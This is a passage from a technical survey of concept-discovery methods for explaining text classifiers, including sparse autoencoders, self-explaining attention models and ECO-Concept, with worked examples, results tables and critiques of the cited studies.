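z = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder computes a score for every feature. TopK then keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by the feature's concept vector, which is a column of W_dec, then sums the results and adds a constant. Training uses no concept labels and adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² over many activations.

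In the clustering example, "dull" has the activation (0.5, 0.5). Suppose an autoencoder has three features with the vectors (1, 0) for plot, (0, 1) for acting and (−0.6, 0.8) for music. For simplicity, suppose also that the encoder uses the same vectors and no constants. The scores for "dull" are then 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. With k = 2, the autoencoder drops music and rebuilds the activation exactly from plot and acting, so it assigns the word both features. With k = 1, it must also drop either plot or acting, much as hard clustering does, and the squared error is 0.25.

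An older design limits the number of active features with an L1 penalty. It replaces TopK with ReLU and adds λ·Σz_j to the training loss, which penalizes every active feature. If the feature vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, a penalty of λ = 0.2 lowers a feature's best score from 0.5 to 0.4, or from 0.1 to 0. The penalty therefore removes weak features but also shrinks the scores of strong ones. TopK avoids this shrinkage and lets the analyst set the number of active features directly, but it gives a comma as many active features as a word full of meaning.

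The example has three features in two dimensions, and real autoencoders also have more features than dimensions. This design follows from the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions if few are active at once. Matrix factorisation also lets concepts share an activation, but Jourdan and colleagues used it to extract only 20 concepts.

### The features of a news classifier

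Kerrigan and colleagues built SAEfarer, an interactive tool for exploring such features in text classifiers. Their main example is a BERT model that sorts articles from the AG News dataset into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. They collected the 768-dimensional activation of every token at one layer and trained an autoencoder with 6,144 features and k = 8, so each token activates about 0.13% of the features.

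Some features are very specific. One responds to the first number in a sports score, another to the Nintendo Wii and DS, and a third to discussion of hostages. However, a description that fits a feature's strongest activations may not fit its weaker ones. One feature activates most strongly on text about nuclear weapons, but its weaker activations seem to concern international conflict in general. Another responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle, but also weakly to "shuttled" in a sentence unrelated to space.

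There are too many features (6,144) to read through, so SAEfarer ranks them by how they relate to the classifier's predictions and errors. The rankings use confusion matrices, which count articles by predicted and true label. Each feature's matrix includes only the articles in which at least one token activates that feature. Here is a made-up example for a feature active in 200 articles.

| | Predicted Business | Predicted Sci/Tech |
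|---|---|---|
| Truly Business | 20 | 10 |
| Truly Sci/Tech | 50 | 120 |

The user selects a predicted label and a true label, and the tool ranks the features by the share of their articles that match.

- Predicted Business and true Sci/Tech gives 50/200 = 25%. This ranking finds features tied to one particular error.
- Predicted Business and true "Any" gives 70/200 = 35%. This ranking finds features tied to a class, whether the prediction is right or wrong.
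- Predicted "Any" and true "Different" gives 60/200 = 30%. This ranking finds features tied to errors of every kind.

The second result would be unremarkable if the classifier assigned 35% of all articles to Business, so the tool can also show how a feature's articles differ from the whole dataset. A feature active in only four articles would score 50% if the classifier misclassified two of them, so the user should also check the activation rate listed in the table. The rankings also don't account for how strongly a feature activates, so the article with "shuttled" counts as much as one about a shuttle launch.

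Even a reliable link between a feature and an error doesn't show that the feature causes the error. The feature in the constructed example might respond to the names of technology companies. Articles that mention those companies often discuss share prices too, and words about the stock market, rather than the company names, could lead the classifier to choose Business. Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings show only correlation.

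Correlation with a label is more useful when the aim is to understand the data. Kerrigan and colleagues contrast their tool with HypotheSAEs, a method that Movva, Peng and colleagues published in 2025. It uses sparse autoencoder features to generate plain-language hypotheses about how texts relate to a target variable. For film reviews, it might generate the hypothesis that reviews with a written-out rating of 8 tend to be positive. This hypothesis concerns the reviews and their labels, so it could be true even if a particular classifier ignored ratings.

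### What five PhD students made of the tool

Kerrigan and colleagues tested SAEfarer with five PhD students whose research relates to interpretability. After training and practice, each student explored the news classifier for 30 minutes and then gave feedback in an interview. The students generally found the rankings clear and helpful, and their ratings on a standard usability questionnaire averaged 79 out of 100, which corresponds to "good".

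The students complained mostly about the features and the evidence for them. Some features had no clear interpretation, and one student said the tool would "be limited by the quality of the SAEs". Others wanted to read whole articles because they could not tell from the snippets whether an apparent error was the classifier's mistake or a wrong label in the dataset. Copying a snippet into the tool's test box did not always reproduce the activation, because words outside the snippet had contributed to it. Most students also wanted to see all the features active in a text together.

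Kerrigan and colleagues suggest trying newer autoencoder designs, other sizes and other sparsity levels, and ignoring the padding tokens added to short texts. These changes may well produce cleaner features. The pilot collected opinions from a few experts and did not compare SAEfarer with another tool, so it is evidence about usability.

### Training the autoencoder with the classification task in view

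An ordinary autoencoder tries to rebuild the whole activation, including parts that the classifier's later layers ignore. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, propose a version called ClassifSAE that concentrates the relevant information in a small group of features. It uses one activation per text, such as that of BERT's start-of-text marker, and needs roughly 10,000 to 100,000 texts. Its training loss has three parts:

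L = λ₁ L_SAE + λ₂ L_class + λ₃ L_sparse.

The first part is the usual reconstruction loss of a TopK autoencoder. The second part trains a small additional classifier to reproduce the original model's predicted labels from only the selected group of features, which encourages the autoencoder to put information about the prediction into that group. The third part discourages features that are active in too many texts. In a batch of 100 texts with a target rate of 10%, each feature may be active in ten texts without penalty, and the loss adds up its scores in the other 90.

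Le Bail and colleagues then discard all features outside the selected group and evaluate the rest with four main measures.

- **Recovery accuracy** is the share of texts whose predicted label stays the same when the rebuilt activation replaces the original.
- **Conditional flip rate** is the share of predictions that change when the researchers remove a concept, counting only texts in which it is active.
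- **ConceptSim** is the average similarity in meaning between texts that activate the same concept, according to a separate language model. The researchers standardise it so that 0 is the average similarity between any two texts in the dataset.
- **Activation rate** is the share of texts in which a concept is active.

They compared ClassifSAE with Yeh and colleagues' ConceptSHAP, a plain TopK autoencoder, independent component analysis (ICA, which looks for statistically independent directions) and HI-Concept, which trains its concepts to influence predictions. Each method extracted 20 concepts from seven language models on four datasets of news, film reviews and tweets. The table gives averages over the datasets for the smallest and largest models.

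| Model | Method | Recovery accuracy | Flip rate | ConceptSim | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | ICA | 99.5% | 2.5% | 0.01 | 100% |
| | ConceptSHAP | 96.5% | 6.6% | 0.25 | 38% |
| | HI-Concept | 99.3% | 29.7% | 0.18 | 39% |
| | Plain autoencoder | 97.4% | 2.0% | 0.31 | 20% |
| | ClassifSAE | 97.7% | 9.9% | 0.45 | 10% |
| Llama (8B) | ICA | 93.6% | 3.7% | 0.04 | 100% |
| | ConceptSHAP | 89.2% | 2.4% | 0.39 | 25% |
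| | HI-Concept | 98.3% | 7.3% | 0.10 | 61% |
| | Plain autoencoder | 88.9% | 16.0% | 0.07 | 42% |
| | ClassifSAE | 96.4% | 17.6% | 0.37 | 10% |

HI-Concept has the highest flip rate for six of the seven models, and ClassifSAE has the highest for the other, Llama. ClassifSAE has the highest ConceptSim for every model except Llama, where ConceptSHAP is slightly ahead. Le Bail and colleagues claim that ClassifSAE leads for every model and task, but this is inconsistent with their own averages. ClassifSAE is also faster to train, taking 14 minutes on AG News with Llama, compared with 46 for ConceptSHAP and 84 for HI-Concept.

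Differences in ConceptSim scores partly reflect how often the concepts are active. ICA's concepts are active in every text, so their score has to be close to 0. A concept active in only a tenth of the texts can score much higher, and ClassifSAE's training loss limits its concepts to roughly that rate. Activation rate doesn't fully explain the scores, though, because ConceptSHAP scores slightly higher on Llama with concepts that are active in a quarter of the texts.

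With up to 20 concepts, each active in about 10% of texts, an average text has at most about two active concepts. These preserve at least 96% of predictions for most models, which is impressive, but a concept could do this by simply restating the class. Le Bail and colleagues show examples of concepts that don't, such as the separate ones they found for a news classifier and named "Tech-Corporations" and "Cybersecurity-Spam".

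### Features that change with the random seed

Autoencoders start training from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then paired the features of two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

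By this standard, two autoencoders with 32,768 features each shared 42% of them on Pythia 160M, a small language model. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the figure was only 30%. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

Many unmatched features were readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activations well, even though its partner in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10. An analyst who trains a single autoencoder will therefore probably miss concepts that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up activation space, but that researchers should not treat them as a complete list of what the model uses.

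Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial answer in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared. On average, features reappeared about 75% of the time, but most reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. This percentage is not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the matching rule and the autoencoders were different.

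Stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict the next word. Removing them did far more damage than removing four times as many unstable features, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. Automatic descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of descriptions of unstable features and 32% of descriptions of stable ones.

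The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but as a group they covered much the same region of activation space in each run. Two autoencoders may capture the same information but divide it up differently, as in the earlier example of p + a and p − a.

This makes seed dependence less worrying for the model as a whole, but anyone analysing a classifier has to be more careful. Gerasimov and colleagues often found surface patterns of this kind among unstable features, and one such pattern, written-out ratings such as "8", mattered to Shi and colleagues' film-review classifier. One remedy is to train several autoencoders and pool the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues used such features as the starting point for new autoencoders, which were more stable and reconstructed activations almost as well.

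More training data also makes features more reproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on the language model Gemma 2 2B, the share of features with a close match in the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction error was already close to the reference's at 5 million tokens, so a low error does not show that the features are reproducible. Ghosh and colleagues also show that more data guarantees the same features only under certain conditions, including that a single best set of features exists. This condition fails if p + a and p − a work as well as p and a.

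These results matter for ClassifSAE, which uses at most about 100,000 activations. The percentages may not carry over, though, because ClassifSAE keeps far fewer concepts, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller autoencoders overlap more across seeds. Training it with several seeds would show which of its 20 concepts are stable.

### Readable features from random networks

Features from an untrained model can also be easy to describe. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares autoencoders trained on Pythia models of various sizes with autoencoders trained on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described a sample of features, and the researchers scored each description by how well it identified the tokens that activate the feature. Trained and random models often received similar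 scores, especially at the larger sizes.

A control experiment suggests why. When the researchers gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred, the scores fell almost to chance. A network with random weights normally starts from the same vector whenever it receives the word "drags", so an autoencoder can learn a feature for "drags" that is trivial to describe but reflects the text rather than anything the network learned.

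Heap and colleagues also found that they could tell trained models from random ones by measuring how widely a feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract, while features in random models remained tied to one or a few tokens. They therefore recommend comparing results with a random model and measuring how abstract the features are, in addition to scoring the features' descriptions.

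In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) take the objection further. They used trained language models but kept part of the autoencoder at or near random values. The restricted autoencoders scored about as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model's behaviour.

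These baselines are only partly random. Some train only the encoder, which determines when each feature is active, while others train only the decoder. Another lets the decoder vectors move as long as they keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, so a vector of length 1 can still have a learned component of 0.6 perpendicular to its starting direction. The results show that good scores are weak evidence of meaningful features, but they don't show that trained features are meaningless.

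Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, while the TopK design, which both SAEfarer and ClassifSAE use, recovered 43%. All four mostly recovered the frequent features. If real activations behave similarly, an autoencoder could rebuild a classifier's activations well and still miss a concept that matters in a few unusual reviews.

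### Simple probes and a retrieval agent

A third objection is that simpler tools, such as probes, may do the same job. A probe is a linear classifier like the one in TCAV. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) cites 2025 work by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, which found that simple probes can match or beat autoencoder features on practical tasks. An analyst who already has labelled plot complaints may therefore do better with a probe. But a probe, like TCAV, misses concepts that nobody thought to label, which an autoencoder might reveal.

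Balasubramanian and Feizi challenge this advantage as well. Their system, HARP, proposes concepts without labels and without training an autoencoder. It gives a language model access to a database of 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each stored with the surrounding text. The language model does not see the text behind the activation it has to explain. It works in a loop:

1. It retrieves the stored activations most similar to the one under study.
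2. It looks for a theme in their texts, such as music.
3. It averages the activations that fit the theme, and may subtract the average of some that don't, to obtain a concept vector.
4. It removes that vector from the original activation and searches again with what remains. If the theme has disappeared from the results, it accepts the concept and looks for the next one.

Balasubramanian and Feizi tested HARP on Gemma 2 9B, a model that generates text, using 200 summaries of US congressional bills and 200 Wikipedia paragraphs. Each passage came with reference concepts written by people. HARP, an existing sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations) each named five concepts from a passage's average activation. Another language model judged how important the concepts were and how much of the passage they covered. HARP scored highest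 on both measures for both datasets, whether the judge compared the answers with the passage or with the reference concepts. The researchers report coverage gains of 1.9 and 1.6 times, apparently over the autoencoder and the oracle respectively.

Some of this advantage may come from the set-up. HARP did poorly on the bills until the researchers added legal documents to its database. They present this flexibility as a strength, since an autoencoder would need retraining, but the added documents also gave HARP help that the autoencoder did not get. HARP's instructions also include example answers, such as "Law and Crime" and "Castles", and specify that concepts should be at that level of generality, which should make HARP's concepts more likely to match human-written ones.

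In a second test, each method had to detect ten specified concepts. HARP generated 25 pairs of sentences for each concept and used them to build a probe. Its average area under the ROC curve was 0.89, compared with 0.70 for the matching autoencoder feature. When the texts without the concept were on closely related topics, the figures were 0.86 and 0.69. These results support using probes, even though the concepts came from the autoencoder's own feature labels. But those labels were generated automatically, so a feature could also score badly because its label was wrong.

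## Finding concepts with attention units trained into the classifier

Clustering, matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders search for concepts in the activations of an already trained classifier. A self-explaining model instead learns its concepts during training, from ordinary class labels. Shi and colleagues do this with attention units that gather words, while two related designs gather short excerpts.

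### Excerpts as concepts

Bouchacourt and Denoyer (2019), in *EDUCE*, describe a classifier that reduces each text to a short list of zeros and ones.

1. For each concept, a recurrent network reads the text and picks one excerpt of 3 to 10 consecutive words.
2. From the average of the excerpt's word vectors, the model computes the probability that the concept is present, and draws a 1 or a 0 accordingly.
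3. A linear classifier predicts the class from the zeros and ones alone.

Nothing in these steps prevents one concept from collecting phrases about oil in one article and about football in the next. The model therefore trains a second classifier to work out, from an excerpt, which concept it belongs to. The full objective is

L = L_output + λ · L_concept,

where L_output is the error in predicting the class, L_concept is the second classifier's error, and λ sets the balance. L_concept is low when a concept's excerpts resemble each other and differ from those of other concepts.

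The table shows results for AG News with ten concepts. To measure how distinct the concepts were, Bouchacourt and Denoyer afterwards trained a new classifier to match excerpts to concepts.

| Model | Accuracy on news topics | Excerpts matched to the right concept |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recurrent network | 92.1% | – |
| EDUCE without L_concept | 88.2% | 31% |
| The same, with a sparsity penalty | 86.3% | 56% |
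| EDUCE | 87.5% | 78% |

EDUCE is 4.6 points less accurate than the ordinary network. Most of the loss comes from representing the text as ten zeros and ones, and only 0.7 points come from keeping the concepts distinct. But distinct concepts need not be meaningful. For example, if a concept's excerpts all contained "after", they would be easy to match to that concept. The concept that Bouchacourt and Denoyer interpret as informatics includes "video display chip" but also "moonwalk to home".

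Antognini and Faltings (2021), in *Rationalization through Concepts*, call EDUCE's overall performance poor and consider it unclear whether its concepts are interpretable. Their own model, ConRAT, also picks one excerpt per concept and decides whether the concept is present, but its predictor reads the words of the excerpts:

p(y) = softmax(Σ_k a_k s_k P_k).

Here s_k is 1 if concept k is present and 0 otherwise, P_k contains the class scores computed from its excerpt, and a_k is a learned weight. The training loss is

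L = L_pred + λ_O ‖MMᵀ − ℓI‖²_F + λ_D L_div + λ_T (ŷ_teacher − ŷ)².

M has one row per concept, with a 1 for each selected word, and ℓ is the fixed length of an excerpt. The off-diagonal entries of MMᵀ count the words that two concepts share, so the second term penalises overlap. For two ten-word excerpts with four words in common, this term equals 4² + 4² = 32. L_div is the average cosine similarity between the concepts' vectors. The last term pulls predictions towards those of a teacher, a separate network that reads the whole text.

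Antognini and Faltings trained ConRAT on beer reviews using only the overall rating. They started with ten concepts and 20-word excerpts, kept the five concepts that overlapped least, and matched these to five aspects of beer by hand. ConRAT's average F1 score against annotated passages was 44.9 out of 100. The best competing method scored 34.8, although it was trained separately on the ratings for each aspect. Jourdan and colleagues compared COCKATIEL with these same ConRAT scores on four of the aspects. Their comparison therefore drew on 20 concepts for COCKATIEL but only five for ConRAT, which makes COCKATIEL's lead less convincing.

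In a further experiment with five concepts and ten-word excerpts, removing the overlap penalty raised ConRAT's accuracy from 89.6% to 91.1% but lowered its F1 score from 26.9 to 18.4. Training for accuracy alone would therefore have favoured the version whose concepts matched human categories less well.

In both models, the network that picks the excerpts reads the whole text. It could in principle recognise a hostile review from all its words and then pick any excerpt that leads to the negative label. The excerpt would still determine the prediction, as designed, but the network would have chosen the label based on the whole text.

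### Two layers of attention

The Abstraction-Aggregation Network of Shi and colleagues works with single tokens. It replaces the usual attention or pooling layer between the encoder and the head with two attention layers.

The first layer consists of the K attention units from the first section, each with a cluster centre g_k and a weight α_{k,t} for every token. Unit k outputs the weighted average of the token activations, v_k = Σ_t α_{k,t} h_t. With 768-dimensional activations, ten units add 7,680 parameters to BERT's 110 million.

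The second layer has a single attention unit, which weighs the K outputs:

u_k = g · tanh(W v_k + b),

β_k = exp(u_k) / Σ_κ exp(u_κ).

The vector g, the matrix W and the constant b are learned. The document vector is Σ_k β_k v_k, and the head predicts the class from it. Because both layers only compute weighted averages, the overall weight of token t in the document vector is

α_t = Σ_k β_k α_{k,t}.

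Suppose a text consists of the words "coach", "nba" and "the", and the network has two units.

| Word | Weight in unit 1 (β₁ = 0.6) | Weight in unit 2 (β₂ = 0.4) | Overall weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "coach" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.48 + 0.04 = 0.52 |
| "nba" | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.06 + 0.32 = 0.38 |
| "the" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10 |

An ordinary attention heat map would show only the last column. The two middle columns add that "coach" and "nba" belong to different groups.

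### Keeping the units apart

Class labels alone give the units no reason to differ, so Shi and colleagues add a diversity penalty to the loss:

L_div = (1/K) ‖AᵀA − I‖_F.

A has one row per token and one column per unit, so AᵀA is a K × K table that compares the units with each other. (AAᵀ would compare the tokens.) The norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In the example, each diagonal entry of AᵀA is 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66 and each off-diagonal entry is 0.17, which gives a penalty of 0.27. If both units had the weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, all four entries would be 0.66 and the penalty would be 0.52. The penalty is zero only if each unit puts all its weight on one token and no two units share a token.

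The penalty therefore encourages concentration as well as variety. Its effect may be visible in an example from Shi and colleagues, an article about a Boston investment firm's advertising campaign. One unit put 0.89 of its weight on a single mention of "boston", and another put 0.96 on a single special character.

The penalty also compares positions in a text, not meanings, so two units can focus on different mentions of "boston" without adding to the overlap. In this article, two units did give much of their weight to that word. Across the business articles, three of the ten units have both "banking" and "economic" among their top ten keywords.

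A different problem arises in the second layer, which may give nearly all its weight to one unit. Shi and colleagues counter this with dropout, which sets randomly chosen β weights to zero during training. The table shows the second-layer weights for sports articles in a network trained without dropout.

| Unit | Weight | Some of its keywords |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.820 | "quarterback", "olympic", "basketball", "hockey" |
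| 7 | 0.087 | "nascar", "celtics", "nba", "boston" |
| 4 | 0.037 | "mets", "yankees", "players", "swimmers" |
| The other seven together | 0.037 | "offensive", "premier", "games" and others |

Unit 1 held 0.82 of the weight and mixed players with sports. With a dropout rate of 0.02, the largest weight for the same class was 0.18. If the network drops units independently, each unit is missing from about one text in 50 at this rate, so an occasional loss was apparently enough to spread the weight. A high rate does harm because other units learn to collect the same words as a unit that may be missing. Shi and colleagues show the comparison for only one class, and it's unclear how much the result would vary between training runs.

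### Scoring words and concepts

To find the keywords for a class, Shi and colleagues add up the attention each word receives across the training texts. The importance of word w for class l is

I(w, l) = [Σ_{x ∈ X_l} Σ_{t: x_t = w} α_t] / (n(w) + γ),

where X_l contains the training texts that the model assigns to class l (whatever their true labels), n(w) is the number of times w occurs in the whole training set, and γ is 1,000 in the experiments.

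Suppose γ is 1,000 and "coach" occurs 2,000 times, with a total weight of 300 in texts classified as Sports. Its score is 300/(2,000 + 1,000) = 0.1. If "the" occurs 1.6 million times with a total weight of 1,600, its score is only about 0.001. A surname that occurs once with a weight of 0.9 scores 0.9/1,001, or about 0.0009. Dividing by the count lowers the scores of common words, and adding γ to the count keeps a word from scoring high because of a single occurrence. Shi and colleagues write the score as a probability, but the scores of all words do not add up to 1, so they are better read as a ranking.

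Replacing α_t with α_{k,t} gives the keywords of unit k. The importance of the unit itself is

I(k, l) = Σ_{x ∈ X_l} β_k / N,

where N is the number of training texts. With five equally common classes, the ten importances for one class should add up to about 0.2 by this formula. The published ones add up to 0.95 for Business and 0.98 for Sports, so Shi and colleagues seem to have divided by the approximate number of texts per class. This does not affect the order of the concepts within a class.

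Both scores measure how much attention a word or unit receives. Neither measures how much the prediction would change without it.

### Ten concepts for the news

Shi and colleagues tested the network on 50,000 news articles in five classes, the IMDB film reviews and 40,000 Amazon reviews of beauty products. The table compares its accuracy with that of plain attention, using ten concepts and a dropout rate of 0.02. Longformer is a pretrained model for long texts.

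| Encoder | Attention | News | Film reviews | Beauty reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Plain | 92.28% | 92.60% | 93.72% |
| BERT | Two-layer | 92.14% | 92.14% | 93.58% |
| Longformer | Plain | 92.04% | 93.74% | 94.50% |
| Longformer | Two-layer | 91.64% | 92.86% | 93.75% |

With BERT, adding the concepts lowered accuracy by less than half a point. With Longformer, it lowered accuracy on the two sets of reviews by 0.6 to 1.6 points in all eight combinations of dropout rate and number of concepts that Shi and colleagues tried. This is still a much smaller loss than EDUCE's, probably because the head receives a full document vector rather than ten zeros and ones.

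The next table lists the ten units of the news classifier, with a few of their top keywords in two classes.

| Unit | Score, Business | Keywords, Business | Score, Sports | Keywords, Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.173 | "inc", "corp", "massachusetts" | 0.119 | "jr", "fox", "espn" |
| 1 | 0.168 | "economy", "retailer", "company" | 0.176 | "quarterback", "player", "striker" |
| 7 | 0.151 | "biotechnology", "banking", "tech" | 0.165 | "nhl", "mets", "soccer" |
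| 6 | 0.124 | "economic", "health", "banking" | 0.147 | "tennis", "sports", "soccer" |
| 4 | 0.107 | "financial", "economic", "banking" | 0.139 | "baseball", "basketball", "nba" |
| 9 | 0.086 | "boston", "massachusetts", "cambridge" | 0.060 | "philadelphia", "indianapolis", "boston" |
| 5 | 0.056 | special characters, "itunes", "inc" | 0.055 | quotation marks, "sides", "newcomers" |
| 2 | 0.054 | "economist", "executive", "spokesman" | 0.100 | "coach", "manager", "commissioner" |
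| 3 | 0.026 | special characters, "the", "t" | 0.022 | quotation marks, "the", "whole" |
| 10 | 0.000 | "comment", "insurance", "search" | 0.000 | "finishes", "gymnastics", "becomes" |

Units 9 and 2 are the easiest to name because they collect places and occupations in both classes. Unit 1 is harder to name because its keywords are businesses in one class and athletes in the other. Shi and colleagues describe it as business terminology or sports terminology, depending on the class. A single vector g₁ produces both lists, so the activations of "retailer" and "quarterback" must have something in common. Perhaps both words tend to name the main actor in a story, but the keywords are not enough to confirm this.

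Shi and colleagues call units 5, 3 and 10 meaningless and say that such concepts have the least influence. Their own scores only roughly support this, since unit 5 slightly outranks occupations in Business. In the article about the Boston investment firm, unit 5 had a weight of 0.10, more than twice that of unit 4, which mostly picked out "investment". A unit that attends mainly to punctuation may still contribute to the classification. The encoder mixes information across positions, so the activation at a dash may carry information about the surrounding sentence that the keyword list doesn't show.

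The researchers assigned all these meanings themselves by reading the keywords. They ran no user study, so there's no evidence on whether other readers would give unit 8 the same name or also reject unit 5.

### What "boston" revealed

The twenty strongest words for Business include "boston", "massachusetts", "cambridge" and "somerville". Shi and colleagues checked the data and found that many of the business articles came from *The Boston Globe*. The network had partly learned to recognise a newspaper, much as the film-review classifier had learned to recognise written-out ratings. It might do worse on business news from another city, although the researchers didn't test this.

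The word list contributed more to this finding than the concepts did. A reader who saw only the name "locations" for unit 9 would have no reason to suspect a bias, because business stories naturally mention places. The bias shows in the keywords under the name, but the simpler ranking of single words had already revealed it.

To check that the keywords matter, Shi and colleagues built a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats words as independent pieces of evidence. For each test document it takes only the five words with the highest attention weights, and for each class it multiplies their scores:

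score(l) = Π_w (I(w, l) + λ).

The constant λ keeps the product from becoming zero when a word's score is zero. The model predicts the class with the highest product.

| Dataset | Agreement with the two-layer network | Network's errors when they agree | Network's errors when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 84.4% | 5.6% | 20.2% |
| Film reviews | 85.5% | 5.1% | 21.2% |
| Beauty reviews | 84.7% | 4.5% | 16.0% |

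Agreement of about 85% from five words is impressive, especially for news, where guessing among five classes would give about 20%. The last two columns also show that the network is more likely to be wrong when there is disagreement, so disagreement can be used as a warning in practice.

The check is weaker evidence about the concepts. A network with plain attention, which has no concept units, agreed with its own naive Bayes classifier equally often (84.0%, 86.0% and 85.5%), so the result supports the keywords but not the way the units group them. The result also shows that the keywords predict the network's label, but this doesn't quite show that the network relies on them, because two accurate classifiers will agree on most texts even if they use different words. A comparison with a naive Bayes classifier that used five words chosen without attention would have shown how much the attention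 weights add.

### Slots that compete for words

A unit in the Abstraction-Aggregation Network has to distribute a total weight of 1 over the tokens of every text, even when nothing relevant is there. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, avoid this by normalising in the other direction. Their model, ECO-Concept, has M slots, each with a learned vector called a prototype. The weights are

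A = φ((W_q C)(W_k X)ᵀ / √D),

where C contains the prototypes, X contains the token activations, W_q and W_k are learned matrices and D is the number of dimensions. The function φ is a softmax that sets small weights to zero, and it runs over the slots for each token. The slots compete for tokens in the sense that a higher weight in one slot means lower weights in the others. A slot for occupations can now stay near zero in a review that mentions none. In exchange, every "the" has to go to some slot.

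The head of ECO-Concept receives much less information than the head in Shi and colleagues' network. For each slot, the model adds up the weights over all tokens,

t_m = Σ_l A_{m,l},

and the class scores are W t, a weighted sum of these totals. Each concept therefore contributes exactly its total times a fixed weight. Even so, ECO-Concept matched or slightly exceeded the accuracy of an ordinary RoBERTa classifier on all seven datasets, with 93.7% for both on film reviews. Sun and colleagues chose the strengths of the loss terms for classification performance, and the next-best settings reached 92.9% to 93.4% on the same reviews.

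Two loss terms shape the slots during the first phase of training. Both use a slot's feature vector, the weighted average of the linearly transformed activations it attends to.

- **Consistency** penalises the squared distances between a slot's feature vectors in the texts that activate it most strongly.
- **Distinctiveness** rewards large squared distances between the average feature vectors of different slots.

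In the published formulas, the distinctiveness loss and its weight (−0.01) both have minus signs. The signs cancel, so the term as written would pull the slots together, and one of the signs is presumably a mistake. Removing the term reduced the share of concepts that a language model judged distinct on restaurant reviews from 60% to 30%, which suggests that the actual training pushed the slots apart.

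These terms only compare vectors, and two vectors can be close even when a reader would see little in common between their texts. Sun and colleagues therefore add a second phase that uses language models in place of human readers.

1. GPT-4o receives the ten texts that activate a concept most strongly, with the weight of each token, and summarises the concept in at most ten words or answers that it finds no relation.
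2. GPT-4o-mini receives the summary and up to 100 other texts, and marks each token 1 if it fits the summary and 0 if it does not.
3. Training continues with an extra loss that pulls the slot's weights towards these marks.
4. GPT-4o summarises the concepts again. Sun and colleagues freeze the prototypes whose meaning has not changed and repeat the process for the rest. It ended within three rounds.

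The extra loss is

L_com = (1/M) Σ_m I_m · mean ‖A_m − S_m‖²,

where S_m contains the marks for concept m. The importance I_m is the concept's average total t_m multiplied by the sum of its absolute weights in the head, so the loss puts most pressure on the concepts that matter most to the prediction. Suppose a slot gives "the plot drags" the weights 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7, and the marks are 0, 1 and 1. The squared difference is 0.01 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.26. If GPT-4o had found no relation, the marks would all be 0, the difference would be 0.86, and training would push the whole slot towards silence.

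This changes the classifier to suit the explanation. That is legitimate for a self-explaining model, but training could move information the classifier needs from an unreadable slot into a readable one, where the summary would omit it. The two normalisations also conflict. The marks for "the" are probably 0 in every slot, but if its weights add up to 1, as in an ordinary softmax, at least one slot must miss its target.

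People rated ECO-Concept's concepts as clearer than those of three other methods, and they predicted the model's labels more accurately when they saw its explanations. Still, no setting made every concept meaningful. Sun and colleagues are confident that over half of the concepts are meaningful with 20 slots, the number that worked best.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Shi and colleagues read importance directly from attention weights. When they published, researchers already disagreed about whether this was justified. Jain and Wallace (2019) ran two kinds of test on recurrent networks with a standard attention layer in *Attention is not Explanation*.

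First, they compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the prediction with respect to the word, and the change in the output when the word is left out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, the average τ was 0.37 for gradients and about 0.3 for leaving words out. When they replaced the recurrent encoder with one that processes each word on its own, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65.

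Second, they kept the trained network fixed and changed its attention weights. In one negative review, the network attended mainly to "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" and gave practically the same prediction, 0.01 on a scale where 0 is negative. Randomly shuffling that review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They argue that if quite different weights lead to the same prediction, the original heat map can't show which words were responsible.

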